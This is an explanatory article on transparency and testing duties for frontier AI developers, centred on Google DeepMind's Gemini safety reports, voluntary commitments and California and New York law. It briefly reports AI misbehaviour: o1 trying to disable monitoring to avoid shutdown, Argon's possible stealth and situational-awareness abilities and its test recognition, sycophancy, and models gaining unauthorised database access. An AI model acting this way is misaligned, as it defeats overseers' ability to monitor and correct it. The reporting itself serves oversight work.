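# Transparency and testing obligations for large AI developers such as Google DeepMind

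## What is being asked of AI developers, and why

Transparency and testing obligations require the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish how they built and assessed a model, report how it changes afterwards, or let people outside the company test it. Some are law in Europe and a few American states, some are promises companies made to governments, and some are only proposals. They concern a small number of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, whose AI division, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models.

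The duties mostly cover *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws usually set the threshold by the amount of computing power used in training.

### From data to product

A model is a very large set of numbers called *weights*. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units, and during training, software adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards fairly easily, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret.

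The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, divides AI development into six stages, starting with data. Developers gather text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. Outsiders seldom learn much about what data developers used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 32% for openness about where their data came from.

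The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave appropriately. The public knows only what the company discloses about this process.

In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model, for instance by showing it good answers to imitate or by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Developers alternate between adjusting and testing until the results satisfy them. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and others are red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses. A developer builds up a long record of results, including failures that it has since trained away, and outsiders see at most the part it publishes.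 Even when a company mentions outside testers, Bommasani and colleagues want to know how long the testers had, how deep their access was and whether the company paid them.

The developer then builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. A test result may therefore not apply to every product that uses the model. A model that gives dangerous answers in the laboratory may have a filter in the product, and another company may build on the same model without the filter that worked in a test.

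After release, most people use the model through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software use it. Both give *black-box access*, meaning a tester can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see inside the model. Much independent research works this way. Researchers can catch the model giving harmful advice, but they cannot inspect its weights or see how it behaved before the company added safeguards. A few developers release the weights, which allows much closer study but also means the developer cannot recall the model.

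Companies keep fine-tuning their models after release, changing the software around them and connecting them to new sources of information. Users may notice that the answers have changed, but outsiders often have no way to tell whether the company altered the weights, a filter or the hidden instructions it gives the model.

Some models are released late or never because the company uses them in-house first. Bengio and colleagues identify this internal deployment as something outsiders understand especially poorly.

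### Three demands and three audiences

People who call for "transparency" in AI often mean different things. Some want developers to disclose what a system can do, where it fails, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. Developers respond mainly with documents such as model cards and safety reports. A model card is a short public document on a model's uses, limits and test results. A safety report is longer and sets out the company's assessment of severe risks. These terms are used loosely, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) treats "model card" and "system card" as names for the same safety report.

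A *safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules for finding and handling severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It covers the company rather than a single model. Google's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three such frameworks, found that all three call for tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, say when to run them, and set conditions for halting development if safeguards fall short.

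Another demand is that developers disclose how a system may change. A model card describes a model at one moment, so a card that was accurate when published can become outdated if the developer later retrains the model, gives it new tools or uses a stronger version inside the company. Safety frameworks can also become outdated, because companies revise them.

The remaining demand is for outside testing, in which the company lets somebody else produce evidence instead of only describing its own results. Lawmakers have found this much harder to agree on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington research institute CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, found that all nine include a published safety framework, while American states remain split over whether outside evaluation should be compulsory.

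Bommasani and colleagues would often prioritize disclosure to the public, because journalists, academics and civil society groups tend to spot technological harms before governments do. But some material should not be published, such as a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights, which would help a thief. Regulators can receive such details in confidence and act on them. Outside evaluators need access to the model itself and enough time with it.

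Suppose red-teamers find a way to extract weapons instructions from a model. The public could learn that the weakness existed and whether the company fixed it. A regulator might need the method, and an evaluator would need the model itself to check that the fix holds. Timing also complicates disclosure, because Google and others have promised to assess risks before a model is finished. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) asks who should receive the results at that stage.

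### The argument from unequal information

The main case for obligations rests on three claims: developers hold most of the evidence about risk, they gain when that evidence looks good, and people outside the company, many of whom never chose to use its products, bear part of the harm when things go wrong. If all three are true, a company left to itself will probably publish less bad news than the public needs, even if nobody there lies.

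Few people dispute that developers hold the most evidence about their models. When companies signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said in a statement included in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers themselves understand the inner workings of their models poorly, and that tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. Obligations can make what developers know available to others, but by themselves they cannot fill the gaps in that knowledge.

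Bommasani and colleagues support their claim about incentives with examples from the tobacco and energy industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive stated. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil researchers later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after an engineer warned its own task force that warming could halt world economic growth.

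These cases clearly show what can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because Bommasani and colleagues chose moments at which regulation might have changed the outcome. None of the cases shows an AI company hiding a finding, and some developers have published unflattering ones. OpenAI reported that its o1 model, when led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Still, an outsider cannot know whether a company that publishes some bad news has published all of it. The argument is most persuasive when it rests on this inability to check and doesn't assume bad faith.

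A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still suffer a cyberattack planned with a model's help. Bommasani and colleagues contrast AI with seat belts and cigarettes, where people's own choices can greatly reduce the danger. Lawsuits might shift some of the cost back to the developer, and the tobacco litigation did eventually make internal documents public. But the general tobacco settlement, with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the following 25 years, came only in 1998, when the damage to public health was already decades old.

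The tobacco history also counts against relying on disclosure alone. Independent studies linking smoking to lung cancer were public from the 1950s, and the companies still managed to cast doubt on them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that an independent party has to verify companies' claims, an approach they call "trust but verify". This is why the demands include outside testing.

Most objections concern the burdens and risks of disclosure. Companies have trade secrets to protect, publication can help attackers, and paperwork is a greater burden for a small firm than for Google. These are reasons to think hard about what a developer should disclose and to whom, but they give little support to a developer disclosing only what suits it. An objection that is harder to answer is that governments may not yet know enough to write good rules.

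### The evidence dilemma

Singer, Bateman and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI develops so quickly that a government may entrench policies that do not work if it acts early, or leave society open to serious harm if it waits for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues had used the term in the same sense in February.

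Disclosure rules are attractive because they generate the evidence that later rules will need. Singer and colleagues interpret SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, this way. Companies design their own methods of managing risk, since they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind those methods. Government bodies gain powers to check the companies' claims. Because the state does not write a particular method into law, a method that turns out badly is not imposed on every company.

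According to Singer and colleagues, some dangers went from hypothetical to documented in the year after SB 53 passed: models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. That makes waiting look riskier. It also makes verification more important, because a state that can't check companies' claims has to take them on trust. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to strengthen its capacity for verification.

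### What Google and others promised

In July 2023, before most of the laws were passed, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits companies to having their models red-teamed by their own staff and by independent experts, protecting unreleased weights against theft, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. It also commits them to publishing a report for every significant new model within scope, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.

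The original commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company releasing a model slightly weaker than a rival's could argue that it did not have to produce a report. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best model. Companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

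The testing promise also had gaps. An Associated Press story, published by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that outside experts might test an early version of a model that the company then trains further before release.

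Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies averaged 53%. Google scored 76.7%, behind OpenAI at 83.3% and Anthropic at 80%, and Apple came last at 13.3%. Google did not earn the point for sharing non-public information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI).

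A company with a low score may have done more than it disclosed, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues regard this as a design flaw, since nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. The scores also don't show how much of this work the companies would have done anyway.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on severe risks. Sixteen companies, including Google, signed initially, and the total later reached 20. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

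Two paragraphs of the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) deal with openness. In paragraph VII, the companies promise to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the commitments, unless this would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the more sensitive details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Google's home government here is the US government, since Google has its headquarters in the United States, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

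In paragraph VIII, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" allow a company that involves no outsiders to keep this promise by saying so.

The commitments are voluntary. The agreement provides for no inspector or penalties, and each company judges for itself when secrecy is justified. Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the agreement, said at the time that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. In 2025 Nolan and Kahn reported that Google appeared to have broken its commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), 63 British parliamentarians repeated the accusation. Legislators in Europe and several American states have since made parts of the commitments compulsory.

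## What Google DeepMind discloses today and what it keeps closed

The British parliamentarians were complaining about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released before publishing anything about the model's safety. Google has since gone from a six-page model card to a 217-page safety report, but it still does not disclose most facts about how it builds its models.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode

On 25 March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that anyone could use for free. It claimed the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no safety results. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the lawmakers' letter, reports that Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental". A few days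 later Fortune (2025) asked Google whether American or British government evaluators had received the model. Google did not answer, though a spokesperson said the model had been tested internally before release. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the magazine that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards.

Google published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, along with a "preview" version of the model that PauseAI describes as essentially the same. The six-page card did not mention outside testing. Fortune reported that the policy adviser Kevin Bankston called its safety information "meager". Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at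 regular cadences, including one coming soon".

On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that gave results from specific tests and mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. By 9 May, when Google updated the card again, the promise of separate reports had disappeared from the introduction. A longer technical report in June did not name the testers either.

PauseAI published the lawmakers' letter on 29 August with 60 signatures, which later rose to 63. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) that the signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on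 a set timetable, and to name every government agency and outside group that tests a model, with the dates.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, and other outside groups take part in rigorous checks of its models, including Gemini 2.5. The statement is true but leaves out that the institute received Gemini 2.5 only after the public release, which Google also told TIME. Google gave the magazine the names of three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This was five months after the release, and Google had not named them in its own reports.

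Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends partly on how strictly one reads them. PauseAI accuses it of violating the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and the letter of paragraph VIII, on explaining outsiders' role. But under paragraph I, companies agreed to consider outside results only "as appropriate", which does not oblige them to give a government early access, and paragraph VIII sets no deadline. The strongest point against Google is that it did not answer when journalists asked about government testing, which companies promised to explain under paragraph VIII.

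The "experimental" label is also hard to defend, because the risk from a model that anyone can use does not depend on what the company calls it. Google had earlier used the label for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is missing from the list of cards on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. A footnote there says the company released it "as an experimental model only". The page also gives only one date per card, for its publication or latest update. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed under 27 June 2025, so the list does not show that the model's first card was three weeks late.

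Google's rivals had similar lapses that spring. Nolan judged Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Both OpenAI and Google avoided or postponed a report by deciding for themselves what kind of release they were making.

### How Google decides that a model is dangerous

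Google's longer reports follow the steps in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Staff first identify the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm. They then define the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so, which Google calls a *critical capability level*. A model that reaches this level could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards.

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The September version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also has an exploratory section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Version 3.1 adds a second set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels.

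Google's staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. For each attack, they asked one or two specialists what resources each step had required and how much of it AI could automate. A model reaches the resulting critical level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Google tests a new frontier model against these levels for its first release outside the company. For later versions, it repeats the assessment only if benchmarks show a meaningful new ability or a material improvement. It also sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. If the evidence is too uncertain to show whether a model has reached a critical level, Google's policy is to label the model "cannot rule out" and add safeguards as if it had.

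### The Gemini 3 Pro report

In November 2025 Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. The report concluded that the model had reached none of the critical levels and was acceptable to release. Unlike the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, it has enough detail for readers to challenge its conclusions.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. Google judged that the model had crossed the alert threshold but not the critical level, and kept its safeguards in place. The older set can now barely distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so Google's conclusion depends heavily on the newer set. Google also retired its other cyber tests because they added little information. That is reasonable, but it makes Gemini 3 Pro harder to compare with earlier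 models.

Google used several kinds of test for the risk that its model could help with biological and other weapons, because a model can answer exam questions well and still be of little use to a terrorist. Multiple-choice questions measured knowledge. Experts then graded longer answers, and red-teamers played out attack scenarios and compared the model's help with what they could find on the web. They found that the model mainly saved time. Its answers were generally accurate, but in most areas lacked the detail that someone with modest resources would need. The nuclear answers were often accurate and usable, though they added little to what was already online.

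Google also considered early results from a randomised trial at Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. Such a trial is much closer to the actual danger than a quiz. But it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it provides little evidence about what the newer model might add.

Google changed its standards, which makes the biological result harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off the alert for weapons of this kind, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark and no better or worse on a virology troubleshooting test. Yet it did not set off the alert, because Google had revised the framework two months earlier and now considers the threshold better matched to real-world harm. The new threshold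 may well be an improvement, and Google disclosed the change and kept its safeguards. But it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the reassuring result comes from the model and how much from the new threshold.

Outside groups also tested the model with their own methods. Google refers to those who tested for weapons risks only as "third party evaluator(s)". One exercise found that the model might save trained users time on chemical and biological tasks but gave less-trained users minimal help and sometimes made things worse. In another, testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google describes both findings as consistent with its own, but readers cannot verify this.

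Outside testers evaluated an earlier version of the model. Google says that the final version's capabilities were not materially different, and that the company ran limited extra weapons-related tests to confirm this.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quoted the company as saying that it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. The safety documents came out on 13 October, after the defenders had used the model for 13 days, along with a blog post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The documents seem to have come out at about the same time as the wider release, since Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote on 28 October that Argon's release had been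 "just two weeks ago". The defenders' 13 days without the documents were still far better than the three-week wait for a card on a model that was already open to everyone.

The model card is 14 pages long, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217. The report starts with safeguards: how Google trains the model to behave, filters requests, monitors accounts and limits the damage a misbehaving model could do. It then covers assessments of weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and tests of how well the safeguards resist attempts to get around them. A long chapter deals with loss of control.

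Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching a critical level for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. It also could not rule out that Argon had reached a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities to act without monitors noticing and to work out facts about its own circumstances. A model with these skills might evade human oversight. Eleven months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had solved only 3 of 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests.

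"Approaching" is a vague word for such a finding. Google had defined the category more clearly in the Gemini 3 Pro report, as "cannot rule out being at" the level. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews developers' safety documents at length, also found Argon's table of thresholds confusing.

In three new assessments, Google examined how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind, what overall risk of losing control its models might pose, and how Argon tends to behave when it could cheat or overstep its instructions. In the first, it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI now does some parts of the work. Outsiders have almost no way to investigate this themselves, so even a summary from the company is useful.

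The report has a general section on independent external testing and one each for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Judging by the page numbers in the table of contents, each is about a page long, while Google's own assessment of manipulation is about eleven. The table of contents lists no external testing section under the assessments of loss of control or automated research. Google relies most on information from inside the company in these two areas, so an independent opinion would add most there.

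Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating to use. He often came across scores and had "no way to tell what they meant". He also accused Google of choosing comparisons so that Argon always wins. The report compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, and he found the problem clearest in the tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Google reports in the card that red-teaming "satisfied required launch thresholds", but this doesn't show how hard those thresholds were to meet.

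More broadly, Mowshowitz worries that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement, instead of committing to act on a particular result. He thinks this works if the company takes safety seriously but fails completely otherwise. He considers the decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable so far. He notes that Argon recognises tests more often than earlier Gemini models, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

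Google replaced Argon five weeks after publishing the report. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, as The Indian Express reported, and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google gives some figures in its announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, such as a 0.09% rate of misaligned actions on one set of tests. Other claims are relative. Google states that its monitors raised fewer alerts for Neon than for Carbon, whose rate was "already low", but it gives neither rate and refers readers to the model card for details.

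### What stays closed

Google's documents have grown mainly in what they disclose about testing, and they contain much less about how the company makes a model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that it gives more information about training data than earlier cards did. It lists the kinds of sources used, including public datasets, web pages, licensed material, data from users of Google products and AI-generated text. It does not give the amount from each source or identify the licensed collections. A publisher or an author cannot find out from the card whether Google trained the model on a particular book.

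The card describes the architecture only in outline. Gemini 3 Pro is a "mixture of experts", which means each piece of input passes through only some of the model's weights. It therefore needs less computation to run than its total size would suggest, but the card does not disclose that size. Google says it trained the model on its own TPU chips and names the software it used. It does not disclose how many chips it used or for how long, so readers cannot calculate the total computation used in training and compare it with the legal thresholds.

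| Item | What Google discloses | What it keeps closed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (Gemini 3 Pro) | Broad types of source | Amounts, and the names of licensed collections |
| Size (Gemini 3 Pro) | Nothing | The number of weights |
| Architecture (Gemini 3 Pro) | The general design | The number and size of its parts |
| Computing power (Gemini 3 Pro) | Type of chip and software | Number of chips, training time and total |
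| Safeguards (Gemini 4 Argon) | Types of filter and monitor | Most details of how they work |
| Outside weapons tests (Gemini 3 Pro) | Summaries of the findings | The testers' names |

In the 2.5 Pro cards, Google promised a detailed technical report for each family of models. That promise is also missing from the introductions to the Gemini 3 Pro card and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), where Google says only that it may update the card from time to time. The Argon report is far longer than any card, but its subject is safety and security.

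Google DeepMind has also become more careful about publishing research. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times*, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its internal vetting and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Their sources were mostly anonymous, and the company said that its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field. Some safety research continued to appear. For example, the stealth and situational awareness tests in the Gemini 3 Pro report come from a paper that Google DeepMind researchers published in May 2025. An embargo on commercially valuable methods would mostly limit what outsiders can learn about how Gemini works, which is also the subject the model cards cover in least detail.

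### How Google compares

Researchers from Stanford and other universities score how open AI companies are in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company earns one point for each of 100 items it discloses about how it builds a model, the model itself, and how it distributes and monitors the model.

In the December 2025 edition, Google scored 41, about the average for the 13 companies. Anthropic scored 46, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. IBM scored highest, at 95, so a company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. However, IBM's models do not compete with the best from Google or OpenAI, and it may have fewer valuable secrets to protect. The researchers found companies least open about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

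The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, and Google's fell from 47 to 41. These figures may overstate the change in behaviour, because the researchers added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored several secretive companies, including xAI, for the first time. Google's six-point drop could come largely from harder questions. The index predates the Argon report, but most of what Google added there concerns tests and safeguards, which would not earn it points for data or computing power.

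The ranking is different for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what seven developers had published about biological and chemical risks. It rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations over 16 pages, and listed the consulting firm Deloitte as a red-teamer. It rated Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. Google gave numerical results and compared them with those of other models and, to some extent, with human performance.

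DeepSeek had published no such tests for its R1 model, but anyone can download R1's weights and count them, which nobody outside Google can do with Gemini. A single transparency score tends to hide whether a company has been open about the model itself, its dangers, or both.

The safety frameworks have also received poor marks. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them, including Google's, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

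Almost all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a clear level of capability at which development would pause, and a systematic search for unknown dangers. Google's definitions, for example, refer to harm at "severe scale" without giving a number. These scores are only for the documents, though, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires.

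Publishing a company's full reasoning lets outsiders look for mistakes in it. Google DeepMind published a *safety case*, a structured argument that a risk is acceptably low. It argued that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the case and raised new concerns, serious enough to affect how far anyone should rely on it when making decisions. They also recommended what information developers should give reviewers, since a published argument may leave out evidence that a reviewer needs.

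## What the law makes developers publish

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, no frontier AI law yet required it to publish anything about the model's safety. Since then, the European Union's AI Act has begun to apply to the most capable models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The three state laws, which share most of their wording, require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined. The European rules rely more on documents that developers send to a regulator.

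California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 bring the act into line with California's. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

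### Which companies the laws cover

The three states use the same two tests. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Because affiliates count, low revenue of its own would not exempt Google DeepMind.

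Engineers usually estimate the computation used in training with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (also called weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. When the model processes a token, each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The software then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, so real totals are usually a little higher.

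The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models such as Gemini 3 Pro. A model of this kind with 5 trillion weights that uses 500 billion of them for each token needs roughly as much computation as an ordinary model with 500 billion weights.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This is above California's threshold. With half as many tokens, the total is 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold but six times the European one of 10^25. That model could still cross California's threshold later, because the law also counts the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Another 4 × 10^25 operations would bring it to the threshold.

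The EU's safety duties cover companies that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model for the European market, according to a comparison of the four laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The European rules have no revenue test. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the computing threshold or include one below it.

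### What a computing threshold misses

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a developer can estimate before training starts how much computing power it will use, but can only find out what the model is able to do by testing it later. However, computing power is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as the technology improves.

Better methods and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation, so a model below the computation threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it two years ago. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities. California's definition does not mention the computation used to train the large model.

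A company can make a model more capable after training by giving it more time to work on each problem, connecting it to software tools or running hundreds of copies as a team. None of this adds to the total computation used in training. The state laws also leave out specialised models, because they cover only models "designed for generality of output". A model built only to design proteins would fall outside them however much computation it used, even though it might help somebody make a weapon.

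Newsom made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Yet the law he signed a year later uses the same figure of 10^26. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed.

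California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a particular model, which they currently cannot do for Gemini.

### What developers must write

A large developer in California must publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Google's Frontier Safety Framework covered several of these before the law existed. More importantly, the law requires the company to "comply with" its framework. Google had voluntarily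 promised in Seoul to publish a framework and follow it, and California can now fine it for breaking that promise.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

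Under SB 53, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form. Findings about how much a model adds to public information therefore matter legally. For example, if Google is right that Gemini 3 Pro's nuclear answers added little to what was online, the answers themselves probably do not create a catastrophic risk. A developer can also comply with the law without publishing anything about discrimination, privacy or its chatbot's effect on depressed teenagers.

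The developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model or substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report gives only the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to include anything more.

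A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put these in a model card. The law sets no minimum length, and a company can describe the "extent" of outside involvement without naming anyone, as Google did for the weapons tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test.

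SB 53 does not require companies to disclose a model's size, its architecture or the computation used to train it. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

New York's amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's ten topics but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles them. That wording could matter if a court has to decide whether a vague framework is good enough. Large developers must also file a statement with the state every two years identifying their main owners and contact people, and they share the cost of the office that supervises them. This office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can write further reporting rules itself, whereas California's agencies can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions.

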